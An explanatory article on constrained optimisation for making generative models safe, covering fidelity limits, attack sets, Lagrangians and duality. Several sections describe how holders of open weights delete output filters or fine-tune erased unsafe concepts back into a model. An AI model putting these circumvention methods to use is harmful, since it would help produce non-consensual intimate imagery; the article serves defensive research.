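# Constrained optimisation for safe generative models: rejecting unsafe content while limiting the loss on benign prompts

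## What is being protected, and what is a constrained optimisation problem?

Constrained optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with making one quantity as small or as large as possible while keeping another within a limit. Making a generative model (one that produces images or text on request) safe is a problem of this kind. The developer wants as little unsafe output as possible, such as sexual images of real people, while keeping the results of harmless requests about as good as before. Reducing unsafe output usually makes those results worse. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, makes the problem harder because anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

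Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned providers from placing on its market AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Recital 12 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends the ban to general systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible. It does not specify how well those safeguards must hold up if someone retrains the model.

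### A text-to-image model and its fine-tuning

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, a proposed defence for such models, write the system as three functions that run one after another:

$$M = M_{dec} \circ M_{diff} \circ M_{enc}$$

The modules run from right to left. The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers called the conditioning vector. Guided by that vector, the diffusion module turns random noise, step by step, into a small compressed version of an image. The decoder expands this into a full-size image. Li and colleagues tested their defence on Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models whose diffusion module is a neural network called a U-Net.

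The diffusion module learns its job by restoring spoiled images. As Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, describe it, training takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $z$ in a known proportion:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

A larger $t$ means more noise and less picture. The network receives only the mixture and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. A network that can predict the noise at every noise level can also generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it little by little.

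Fine-tuning is more training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. According to Deng and colleagues, the person fine-tuning can vary the starting weights (some people reset the last layers first), the set of weights to update, and the update rule, including settings such as step size. A popular shortcut, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices beside them. The procedure is the same whatever the examples show, so the steps that teach a model the look of a company's furniture will also teach it to generate sexual images. Li and colleagues say that attackers typically target the U-Net because people ordinarily fine-tune that part.

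### Filters, concept erasure and the white-box adversary

The simplest safeguard is a filter outside the model. An input filter blocks prompts that contain unsafe words, and an output filter checks the finished image. Input filters are weaker because people have found ways to phrase requests without those words. Wording matters much less with an output filter, which gives real protection on a company's own website, where users can only send prompts.

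It stops being one once the developer has released the model. A white-box adversary is someone who holds the weights and the code and can change both. With an output filter $F$ attached, the system is

$$F \circ M_{dec} \circ M_{diff} \circ M_{enc}$$

and $F$ is just the last function in the chain. Whoever deletes it has the original model back, undamaged. A better filter would not help, since its accuracy is irrelevant if it never runs.

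Developers have therefore tried to put the safeguard into the weights. One way is to clean the training data and retrain the model, but *VisualErase* (2026) points out that the web-scale collections of images and captions used for training are very hard to clean completely. Concept erasure instead changes the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or one painter's style, and aims to leave everything else alone. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes several versions. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model with guidance pointing away from the concept, and Concept Ablation maps the concept onto a more generic one. Other methods calculate new values, without training, for the layers where the text influences the image.

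Many of these methods change the link between words and pictures, redirecting what the model does when the prompt mentions the target concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) stresses that the erasure stays tied to the prompts used to carry it out, so a related request in different words can bring the concept back.

Fine-tuning can also bring back an erased concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) took six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with Van Gogh's style erased by a different method, and tried to restore the style with LoRA while keeping the erased models' own weights frozen. Each run took 100 steps with one picture per step, so it saw at most 100 of the 2,000 Van Gogh-like pictures in the training set. In the copy that started out best, 99% of test images were free of the style before fine-tuning, 6.5% after 50 steps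 and none after 100. Four others ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, held up reasonably well, going from 92% to 72.5%. The paper suggests that this quick return could be convenient if the requirement to erase a concept changes later. For sexual content, however, it is a safety problem, and Li and colleagues saw ESD's erasure of such content fail after about two steps.

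Erasure probably blocks access to a concept while leaving most of the model's ability to draw it. The Van Gogh experiment is consistent with this but does not prove it, since people also use LoRA to teach models styles they could not draw before. Whether the ability survived erasure or was learned again makes little practical difference to a developer about to publish weights.

No defence can rule out every white-box adversary, because someone with enough data and computing power can discard the published weights and train a new model. Deng and colleagues therefore use training from scratch as the yardstick. If fine-tuning the protected model takes as much data and computing power, the attacker has gained nothing from the release. A defender can hope to make attacks harder while keeping the model acceptable for everyone else.

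### One dial, a limit and a price

Suppose a model had a single dial, $s$, running from 0 to 1. At 0 the model is as it was. Turning the dial up makes the model safer and makes its benign images worse. Write $U(s)$ for the amount of unsafe output and $C(s)$ for the fidelity lost on benign prompts, and to have some numbers to work with, let

$$U(s) = (1-s)^2, \qquad C(s) = s^2$$

With these curves the first part of the turn buys a lot of safety for little damage, and the last part does the opposite.

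The **objective** is the quantity to make small:

$$\min_s \; U(s)$$

"Minimise unsafe content" is a bad instruction on its own. It sets the safety dial to 1, where the model produces nothing unsafe but benign images are at their worst. A model that answered every prompt with a black square would follow it perfectly.

The **constraint** is the limit that rules this out. The developer decides on a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest loss of fidelity that is acceptable, and requires

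$$C(s) \le \varepsilon$$

The settings that respect the limit make up the **feasible set**:

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

With a tolerance of 0.04, the allowed settings run from 0 to 0.2. Unsafe output falls throughout this range, so the best choice is the upper limit, 0.2, where $U$ has dropped from 1 to 0.64. This is the largest reduction the model can achieve at this tolerance. Reducing unsafe output further requires accepting worse images or finding a better model.

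Finding a better model means moving towards the **Pareto front**, the collection of settings that nobody can improve on one count without losing on the other. Formally, $s$ is on the front if

$$\text{no } s' \text{ has } U(s') \le U(s) \text{ and } C(s') \le C(s), \text{ with one of them strict}$$

With a single dial, every setting is on the Pareto front, because any change trades safety against the quality of benign images. A real model has hundreds of millions of weights, and most ways of changing them harm benign images more than is necessary for the safety they gain. The goal of training is to reach the front. The developer chooses where on it to stop by setting $\varepsilon$, and that choice is a judgement about what the images are worth.

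Ordinary training pushes down one number and has no built-in way to respect a separate limit. The **Lagrangian**, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, gets round this by turning the limit into a charge:

$$L(s, \lambda) = U(s) + \lambda\,\bigl(C(s) - \varepsilon\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the **multiplier**, and it sets how much each unit of lost fidelity adds to $L$. In this example, the setting that minimises $L$ for a given $\lambda$ is $s = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$, $s$ is 0.2, which is the right answer. With $\lambda = 1$, $s$ is 0.5 and the fidelity loss is 0.25, more than six times what the developer meant to allow. With $\lambda = 9$, $s$ is 0.1, which leaves three quarters of the allowance unused and $U$ at 0.81.

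The method therefore works if the penalty weight is right, but a developer who knows how much loss on benign prompts is acceptable does not know in advance which weight will keep the loss within that tolerance. Many erasure methods never set a tolerance. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* observes that they add a loss term that encourages the model to preserve other content. In effect, the developer chooses a weight for that term and accepts whatever fidelity results.

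The correct multiplier also carries information. If $U^*(\varepsilon)$ is the least unsafe output attainable at tolerance $\varepsilon$, then at the solution

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{dU^*}{d\varepsilon}$$

which is the safety that a little more tolerance would buy. Here $\lambda^*$ is 4, so raising the tolerance from 0.04 to 0.05 ought to lower $U$ by about 0.04, and the exact figure is 0.037. Had the developer been willing to accept any loss up to 1, the limit would never bite and the price would be zero. These neat answers depend on curves that are smooth and bowl-shaped. The losses of a neural network are not bowl-shaped, and the method needs more care there.

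### How researchers score safety and fidelity

$U$ and $C$ were given for the dial, but for a real model researchers have to build them from tests, and each of the usual tests misses something.

**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of unsafe prompts that produce an unsafe image. Li and colleagues generate five images per prompt from different random starting points, have four people judge them, and count the attack as successful if at least one image is unsafe. If each image has a 10% chance of being unsafe, five attempts give an ASR of $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, so ASRs from papers that allow different numbers of attempts are not directly comparable. ASR covers only the prompts in the test. It also does not measure usefulness, so the black-square model scores zero.

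**CLIP score** measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that converts both text and images into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two, usually multiplied by 100. A high score is desirable for benign prompts and a low one for unsafe prompts. Even a plain black image scores well above zero. Li and colleagues found that such images score between 15.1 and 15.7 on three sets of unsafe prompts, while erased models scored above 32 after fine-tuning restored what had been erased. A score of 16 on unsafe prompts therefore means the pictures show almost nothing of what was requested. Scores in between are hard to interpret because CLIP does not measure harm. A decently clothed figure in the setting the prompt described could score the same as a badly drawn unsafe one.

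**Fréchet Inception distance (FID)** compares two collections of images. A separate network extracts features from every image, and FID measures how much the averages and spreads of those features differ between the collections. Lower is better. FID doesn't take the prompts into account, so a model that drew excellent dogs when asked for cats, and excellent cats when asked for dogs, could still score well. It can also hide rare failures, since the distance would hardly change if one benign prompt in 200 returned a blank image.

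**LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity)** measures how different two pictures are, again using the features that a trained network extracts. A lower score means the pictures are more alike, and an image compared with itself scores 0. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an LPIPS of 0.78, so its images must have been compared with something other than its own output from the same noise, presumably the photographs that the captions came from. If so, LPIPS is a poor detector of damage, since two good pictures of "a dog on a beach" may have very little in common.

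**False-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of benign prompts that wrongly trigger the defence. It counts only refusals, so it doesn't capture images that come out blurred or missing half their subject. It also depends heavily on the choice of benign prompts. Li and colleagues use captions from MS COCO, a collection of photographs of common objects, and a defence against sexual content is unlikely to misfire on a bus or a bowl of fruit. Mistakes are more likely on harmless prompts that resemble sexual content, such as a swimmer, a marble statue or a medical drawing. *Beyond Text Prompts* similarly criticises erasure benchmarks because most test how thoroughly a method removes the target concept, and few test whether it preserves similar but harmless ones.

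## How is the defence written as an objective and a limit?

Li and colleagues put the defence of a text-to-image model in the same form as the dial example, with one quantity to minimise and one limit to respect. They start from three goals. The model should produce nothing unsafe when someone gives it an unsafe prompt, it should still produce nothing unsafe after an adversary has fine-tuned it, and on benign prompts it should behave much as it did before. In symbols:

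$$M_\theta(p_u)=\varnothing, \qquad \phi(M_\theta)(p_u)=\varnothing, \qquad M_\theta(p_b)\approx M_0(p_b)$$

$M_0$ is the original model and $M_\theta$ the defended one, with weights $\theta$. The prompt $p_u$ is unsafe and $p_b$ is benign. A fine-tuning procedure $\phi$ takes one model and returns another, and $\varnothing$ stands for an image with no unsafe concept.

No real model will manage this on every prompt, so Li and colleagues restate the goals as averages:

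$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_u,\;\phi\sim\Phi}\; S\bigl(p,\,\phi(M_\theta)\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_b}\,\max\bigl\{0,\; S(p,M_0)-S(p,M_\theta)\bigr\} < \varepsilon$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $P_u$ and $P_b$ are the unsafe and benign prompts, and $\Phi$ is the attack set, the fine-tuning procedures that the defender prepares for. $S$ is a score for the image that a model produces from a prompt. The first line covers the first two goals by choosing the weights that minimise the average score on unsafe prompts after the attacker has finished fine-tuning. The second line covers the third goal by ruling out any model whose average drop in score on benign prompts reaches the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

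### What the symbols commit the defender to

Li and colleagues define $S$ only as a measure for assessing generated images, but the defender needs it to be low in the first line and high in the second. A nudity detector would work only in the first line. On benign prompts it would give a score of about zero for any model, so a model that drew only black squares would satisfy the second. The CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt, can be used in both lines. However, a clothed figure in the right setting scores higher than a blank image, so the objective favours the blank image. That suits Patronus, which trains its decoder to return blank images for unsafe content, but it would be less suitable for a developer who prefers harmless substitutes.

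The attack set includes the procedure that does nothing, $\phi(M)=M$, which represents a person who types an unsafe prompt into the unmodified model. Without it, the objective would cover only models that someone had already fine-tuned, and a model that produced unsafe content straight after download could still score well. The weight of this case in the average depends on its probability, which the equation doesn't specify. If doing nothing were one of ten equally likely procedures, plain prompting would make up a tenth of the objective, although it is probably the most common kind of misuse.

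The $\max\{0,\cdot\}$ in the limit counts drops in score and ignores gains. Suppose the defended model scores 3 points lower than the original on one benign prompt and 3 points higher on another. The plain average change is zero, but with the $\max$ the average drop is 1.5 points, so better pictures of buses cannot offset worse pictures of swimmers. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a model forget part of its training data under a different rule, which requires the average loss on most of the remaining data to equal the original model's. This rule lets gains on some examples cancel drops on others. It also prevents the model from improving overall, although no user would object to an improvement.

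The limit is weaker than the third goal, which is to keep outputs similar to the original model's. It compares only scores, so an image of a different dog in a different park passes if it fits the prompt equally well. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) retrains only the text encoder and sets a stricter standard. Given the same benign prompt and random starting point, the original and retrained models should produce visually similar images. Most users probably don't need the images to match that closely.

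A more serious gap is that $\phi$ does not appear in the limit. The limit covers the published model's quality, but not its quality after someone fine-tunes it for a benign purpose. Benign and malicious fine-tuning take the same kind of steps, so a defence that blocks malicious fine-tuning may well block benign fine-tuning too and still satisfy the equation. Many people download open weights to adapt them, so a developer might want a second limit, on quality after benign fine-tuning.

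### The average attacker or the worst one

Suppose $\Phi$ holds ten procedures. Against defence A, nine of them achieve nothing and the tenth restores all the unsafe content. Against defence B, each of the ten restores a fifth of it. The average is 10% for A and 20% for B, so the equation prefers A. Replacing the average over attacks with the worst attack,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_u}\,S\bigl(p,\phi(M_\theta)\bigr)$$

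reverses the choice, since A's worst result is 100% and B's is 20%.

For published weights, the worst case is a better guide to the risk than the average. An attacker can keep a clean copy of the model, try all ten procedures, use whichever works, and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. The average fits an attacker who picks one procedure at random and gives up if it fails. Li and colleagues use both versions. Their main equation takes an average, and their description of the training refers to the strongest adversary in $\Phi$. The algorithm draws one procedure at random in each round, which is closer to the average.

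The worst case also covers only the attacks that the defender included in $\Phi$. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models with 6.9 billion weights each. The developers of one had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and the other had no such filter. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%, so the filter appeared to provide a modest defence. Rosati and colleagues then changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little computation and left its outputs exactly the same. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the filtered model reached 69.3%. These figures are averages over three runs with a spread of several points, but the filtered model's advantage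 had gone. A defender whose $\Phi$ contained only the ordinary fine-tuning procedure would have credited the filter with resistance that a slightly better-informed attacker could remove.

Researchers have not agreed on what belongs in $\Phi$. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and extends the range of attacks to pruning, model merging, direct weight editing and several others. The $\Phi$ in Patronus contains only fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the choice of modifications as an unsolved question, and notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in step size, length and algorithm. It identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running such tests before release.

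### The attacker's budget

The attack set $\Phi$ must be limited to attacks within a budget of data and computing power, and the defence is not guaranteed to hold against attacks that exceed it. If $\Phi$ contained every conceivable attack, it would include training a new model from scratch. The outcome of that attack does not depend on what the defender did, so the worst case would be the same for every $\theta$ and the objective could not be used to compare defences.

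Li and colleagues' equation sets no limit on the attacker's training data or fine-tuning steps. They later tested how much the defence could withstand, and report that attackers with fewer than 2,000 training samples and 500 fine-tuning steps could not break it. With more, the defence began to fail and the model occasionally produced unsafe images.

Rosati and colleagues build the cost of an attack into the definition of resistance. They choose a level $c$ of loss on the attacker's data at which the attack counts as a success, and count the steps $t$ needed to reach it:

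$$\tau(\theta;A)=\min\{\,t:\ \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta_t)\le c\,\}, \qquad \tau(\theta)=\min_{A}\,\tau(\theta;A)$$

$A$ is one attack, $L(\theta_t)$ is the loss after $t$ of its steps, and the second minimum runs over the whole family of attacks. A guarantee of 1,000 steps against one attack covers only that attack, because a guarantee against the family has to hold for the fastest member. Rosati and colleagues note that a guarantee about computing power would have to count any work done before the first step as well as the steps themselves.

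They also allow a fidelity limit on the attacker, so that an attack counts only if the model is still useful afterwards. Patronus has no such condition. That is reasonable for sexual images, because someone who wants them may not care whether the model can still draw other subjects. With a language model that gives dangerous technical help, an attack that ruins the model's general competence may gain the attacker little.

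### The average benign prompt or every one

The fidelity limit is an average too, and an average can hide concentrated damage. Because the $\max$ makes every loss zero or positive, it is possible to work out how much. The share of benign prompts that lose at least $d$ points can be no larger than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{d}$$

Suppose the original model averages 31 on benign prompts and a blank image would score 15, so a complete failure lowers the score for that prompt by 16 points. A tolerance of half a point in the average would still allow blank images for almost one benign prompt in 32. If about 3% of benign prompts concern swimming, sculpture or medicine, the model could fail on nearly all of them and stay within the limit.

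The damage is likely to fall mostly on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, as Cheng and colleagues argue. Because an average over all retained data can hide this damage, they report separately on related and unrelated examples. They found that the average loss on the forgotten data can mislead too. In one experiment, they held it steady while repairing the related examples, but the model's accuracy on the forgotten data still rose. The model had recovered some forgotten items almost completely, while its loss on others had grown enough to keep the average steady.

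The strictest alternative is to apply the limit to every benign prompt separately:

$$\max\bigl\{0,\;S(p,M_0)-S(p,M_\theta)\bigr\}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every benign } p$$

Limiting the loss on each benign prompt protects prompts about swimmers, but a single benign prompt very close to the unsafe ones could then restrict how much safer the whole model can become. Nobody can check every prompt either, so a compromise is to set separate limits for a few vulnerable groups of prompts.

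### Fidelity as the limit, or safety

In Patronus, safety is the objective and fidelity the limit. The original model always satisfies that limit, because its loss compared with itself is zero and $\varepsilon$ is positive. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, use the same arrangement to make language models forget, and set the limit relative to the original model:

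$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le(1+r)\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0),\qquad r>0$$

If the original model's loss on the data to retain is 2.0 and $r$ is 0.05, the new model's loss may rise to 2.1. The paper notes that this guarantees that at least one model, the original, meets the limit with room to spare.

So the problem always has a solution, but the solution may be a model that is hardly any safer. With the dial from the previous section, a tolerance of 0.04 led to a setting of 0.2, which correctly solves the problem but left 64% of the unsafe output in place. Whenever the two goals conflict more than the developer expected, the loss on benign prompts stays within the limit and the model is less safe than expected. The developer has to decide separately whether it is fit to publish.

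Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, a method for language models, turn the arrangement round:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\ge\alpha$$

The forget loss is high when the model predicts the unwanted text badly, so $\alpha$ is a minimum amount of forgetting. The principle is to forget enough but no more than necessary, so training can stop increasing the forget loss once it reaches $\alpha$. Fidelity falls as far as needed to meet this minimum. In the dial model, cutting unsafe output to 0.04 would require a setting of 0.8, with a fidelity loss of 0.64.

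Both arrangements can lead to the same model. Limiting unsafe output to 0.64 gives a setting of 0.2, as did limiting the fidelity loss to 0.04. They differ in which number the developer fixes in advance and which one the optimisation determines.

With safety as the limit, the surprise can be that no model qualifies. This seems impossible at first, since a model that draws only black squares meets any safety limit. Attackers make it possible. Suppose the worst procedure in $\Phi$ restores half of whatever unsafe output the defence removed. What remains after the attack is

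$$\frac{1+(1-s)^2}{2}$$

which never falls below 0.5, even with the dial at 1. A limit of 0.04 then has no solution. With fidelity as the limit, the same attacker causes no mathematical difficulty: the best setting is still 0.2, and 82% of the unsafe output remains. For a developer deciding whether to publish, "no such model exists" is the more useful answer.

Training rarely shows clearly whether any model can meet the safety limits, because a poorly tuned run could look much like one whose limits are impossible to meet. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, make safety the limit for image models, with a separate threshold for each unwanted concept, and have to assume that some model meets all of them. They consider this realistic because each concept covers a narrow part of what the model can draw, though their limits don't account for an attacker. If the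 thresholds are too strict for the network, or wanted and unwanted concepts are closely entangled, they expect the model to keep breaking the limit, the multipliers to swing or stick at their maximum, and benign images to deteriorate badly.

Choi and colleagues compared SAUL with Entesari and colleagues' fidelity-limited method on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. When the models had to forget 1% of the data, the fidelity-limited method still answered 8.3% of the forgotten questions correctly, down from 82.5%, and scored 66.2 on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. SAUL answered practically none and scored 72.8. At 10% the methods were nearly level, with 0.9% and 77.1 for the fidelity-limited method and about 0.3% and 76.9 for SAUL. The result at 1% fits the expectation that forgetting is less complete when fidelity is the limit. But it is weak evidence about the effect of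 choosing one limit over the other, because SAUL also uses other techniques to stabilise training. A simpler method with a forgetting limit but without the main stabilising technique scored 64.8 at 1%, slightly below the fidelity-limited method's 66.2.

Choosing $\alpha$ is also hard because its scale depends on the loss. Choi and colleagues used 10 for TOFU, 0.0015 for a test of hazardous knowledge and 55 for a test on memorised books. A reader can't tell from a value of 55 how often the model will still recite a passage. Choi and colleagues also offer a version in which $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as a target rate of forgetting. Their limit applies to the model before any attack, and they don't guarantee that it will hold if someone teaches the model the material again.

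### A weighted sum has no limit

SafeText shows what happens without a limit. Hu and colleagues minimise

$$L_u-\lambda L_e$$

where $L_u$ measures how far the text encoder's output has moved for benign prompts and $L_e$ how far it has moved for unsafe ones. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 by hand. In this formula $\lambda$ multiplies the safety term, so raising it removes more unsafe content, and they found that it also changes benign images more. The method did well in their tests on direct prompting.

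Entesari and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum keeps rewarding improvement on the data the model should retain, which can interfere with forgetting. The original model already does well on that data, so it is enough to maintain that level, and a limit does not reward doing better than required. When there are several unwanted concepts, Khalafi and colleagues note that some are easier to erase than others, so equal weights produce unequal forgetting. Setting a threshold for each concept lets training give more weight to the concepts that are harder to erase.

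The same weight can change benign images by different amounts in different models. Hu and colleagues tested SafeText on several image models, apparently with the same default weight throughout, and measured LPIPS between images from the original and defended models on ordinary captions. It was 0.16 for one model, 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.34 for two others. A developer who wanted to keep LPIPS below 0.25 could have kept the default weight for the first two models but would have had to search for a new one for the others.

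## When does a Lagrangian give the same answer as the limit?

The model that minimises a weighted sum such as SafeText's is also the best model for some tolerance, even though the sum doesn't contain one. Let $U(\theta)$ be the unsafe output of a model with parameters $\theta$ and $C(\theta)$ its loss of fidelity, and suppose a model minimises $U+\lambda C$ for a positive weight $\lambda$ that the developer chose. No other model can produce less unsafe output without losing more fidelity, because its sum would then be lower. The minimiser is therefore the best model when the tolerance equals its own fidelity loss, whatever the shapes of $U$ and $C$. But the developer has a particular tolerance in mind, and there may be no $\lambda$ that gives the best model for it.

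### Weak and strong duality

The Lagrangian brings the tolerance back:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=U(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl(C(\theta)-\varepsilon\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

For a model that meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is no higher than $U$. Minimising $L$ over all models, including those that break the limit, can only give a lower number. Hence, for every $\lambda$,

$$g(\lambda)=\min_\theta L(\theta,\lambda)\;\le\;P^*$$

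where $P^*$ is the least unsafe output of any model within the tolerance. This inequality is **weak duality**, and $g$ is the dual function. Each $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on $P^*$. The highest of these bounds is $D^*$, and the duality gap is $P^*-D^*$. **Strong duality** means that the gap is zero.

The gap comes from the order in which someone chooses the model and the price. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, write the limited problem as a minimum over models of a maximum over multipliers. Swapping the two gives the dual:

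$$P^*=\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}L(\theta,\lambda)\;\ge\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\min_\theta L(\theta,\lambda)=D^*$$

On the left, $\lambda$ is chosen after the model. If the model breaks the limit, the penalty can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $\lambda$, which rules the model out. On the right, $\lambda$ is chosen first, and the model may then break the limit if the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty.

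### A case where the price works

For the dial, with $U=(1-s)^2$, $C=s^2$ and a tolerance of 0.04, the gap is zero. Calculus gives a set of conditions that the solution has to meet, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

$$U'(s)+\lambda C'(s)=0,\quad C(s)\le\varepsilon,\quad \lambda\ge0,\quad \lambda\,\bigl(C(s)-\varepsilon\bigr)=0$$

By the last condition, the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero if the fidelity loss is below its limit. But $\lambda=0$ would give $s=1$, where the loss is far above the limit of 0.04. The loss must therefore equal 0.04, so $s=0.2$, and the first condition gives $\lambda=(1-s)/s=4$.

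The dual function leads to the same answer. Substituting the dial's best setting for a given price, $s=1/(1+\lambda)$, gives

$$g(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}-0.04\,\lambda$$

| Weight λ | Setting s | Fidelity loss | Unsafe output | Lower bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The bound peaks at $\lambda=4$, where it equals the true optimum. The slope of $g$ is $C(s)-\varepsilon$, the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. This slope is 0.21 at $\lambda=1$ and −0.03 at $\lambda=9$, so measuring it is enough to tell whether $\lambda$ is too low or too high. Methods that adjust $\lambda$ during training rely on this.

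Weak duality also explains why $\lambda$ acts as a price. Changing the tolerance to $\varepsilon'$ shifts $L$ by the constant $-\lambda(\varepsilon'-\varepsilon)$, and when there is no gap it follows that

$$U^*(\varepsilon')\;\ge\;U^*(\varepsilon)-\lambda^*(\varepsilon'-\varepsilon)$$

The multiplier is therefore an upper bound on how much the unsafe output falls per unit of added tolerance, and a lower bound on how much it rises per unit of tightening. Tightening the dial's tolerance from 0.04 to 0.03 must add at least 0.04 to the unsafe output, and it adds 0.044.

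Ramirez and colleagues prove that when both functions are convex (never bending downwards) and a multiplier $\lambda^*$ exists at the solution, the constrained problem's solution also minimises the weighted sum with weight $\lambda^*$. A fixed penalty is therefore a sound method in that setting if $\lambda^*$ is known.

### A front that bends the wrong way

Now suppose that unsafe output is $1-b^2$, where $b$ is the fidelity loss, between 0 and 1. Raising $b$ from 0 to 0.1 removes only 0.01 of the unsafe output, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes 0.19. A model could behave like this if it could still draw a concept until training had damaged most of what the concept shares with harmless images.

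With a tolerance of 0.5, the best permitted model has $b=0.5$ and an unsafe output of 0.75. The Lagrangian is

$$L(b,\lambda)=1-b^2+\lambda\,(b-0.5)$$

The Lagrangian is concave in $b$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. Its value is $1-\lambda/2$ at the left end and $\lambda/2$ at the right end. The minimum is at the left end when $\lambda>1$, which leaves the model unchanged, and at the right end when $\lambda<1$, which removes all of the model's fidelity. At $\lambda=1$ both ends give 0.5, the maximum of the dual function, so the duality gap is $0.75-0.5=0.25$.

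Even with the correct multiplier, $\lambda=1$, minimising $L$ moves away from the right answer, which is the model with $b=0.5$. That model satisfies the KKT conditions, but $L$ peaks there, at 0.75.

Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for another pair of functions, minimising $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports that, on a concave front, the weighted sum jumped between the endpoints as the weight varied, while other ways of combining the two quantities reached points in between.

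Neural-network training seldom finds the global minimum, and occasionally that is an advantage. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) studies the design of stiff structures that use little material. In that problem, a weighted sum can approximate concave parts of the front if the solver stops at a local minimum. The front is concave where curves of locally best designs cross, and presumably a solver can follow one of those curves past the crossing. The example above is a simple arch with no local minimum in its interior, so local minima don't help there.

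### Closing the gap with a coin or a quadratic term

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the untouched model or the ruined one answers each request. The average fidelity loss is 0.5, which the tolerance allows, and the average unsafe output is also 0.5. Allowing random mixtures of models therefore closes the gap between the best single model's unsafe output, 0.75, and the dual value, 0.5.

Mixtures make sense in some fields. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the example of wireless users who interfere with one another. There may be no single power allocation that gives every user the speed they need, but alternating between allocations can do so on average.

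Flipping a coin to choose between the two models is nearly useless as a safety defence. Someone who downloads both models will keep the untouched one. On a company's own website, a person who repeats an unsafe prompt five times has a 97% chance of reaching the untouched model at least once, and half of all harmless requests fail. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, also consider randomisation impractical because the developer has to store and run several models.

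They use an augmented Lagrangian instead, which adds a quadratic term. For the concave example, its simplest form is

$$L_\rho(b,\lambda)=1-b^2+\lambda\,(b-0.5)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(b-0.5)^2$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=4$, this simplifies to $b^2-b+1$. Both ends now have the value 1, and the minimum is the correct value, 0.75, at $b=0.5$. The quadratic term has made the concave curve convex. Any $\rho$ above 2 does this, while at exactly 2 the curve is flat and every model has the same value.

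This form also penalises a model for losing less fidelity than the developer allows. Boero and colleagues use a one-sided version:

$$U+\frac{1}{2\rho}\Bigl[\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(C-\varepsilon)\}^2-\lambda^2\Bigr]$$

The added term is constant beyond a certain amount of slack. In the example, the untouched model scores 0.875 instead of 1, and the minimum stays at $b=0.5$.

Boero and colleagues prove that the augmented method closes the gap without convexity. They require continuous, bounded losses and an objective that is bounded below. The weights that do well on the objective and nearly meet the limits must also form a closed and bounded set. This last condition is doubtful for some networks, since one can enlarge the weights of one layer and shrink those of the next without changing the output. For finite values of $\lambda$ and $\rho$ to suffice, the functions must also be twice differentiable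 and satisfy further conditions at the solution. The proof concerns the global minimum, which training may not find.

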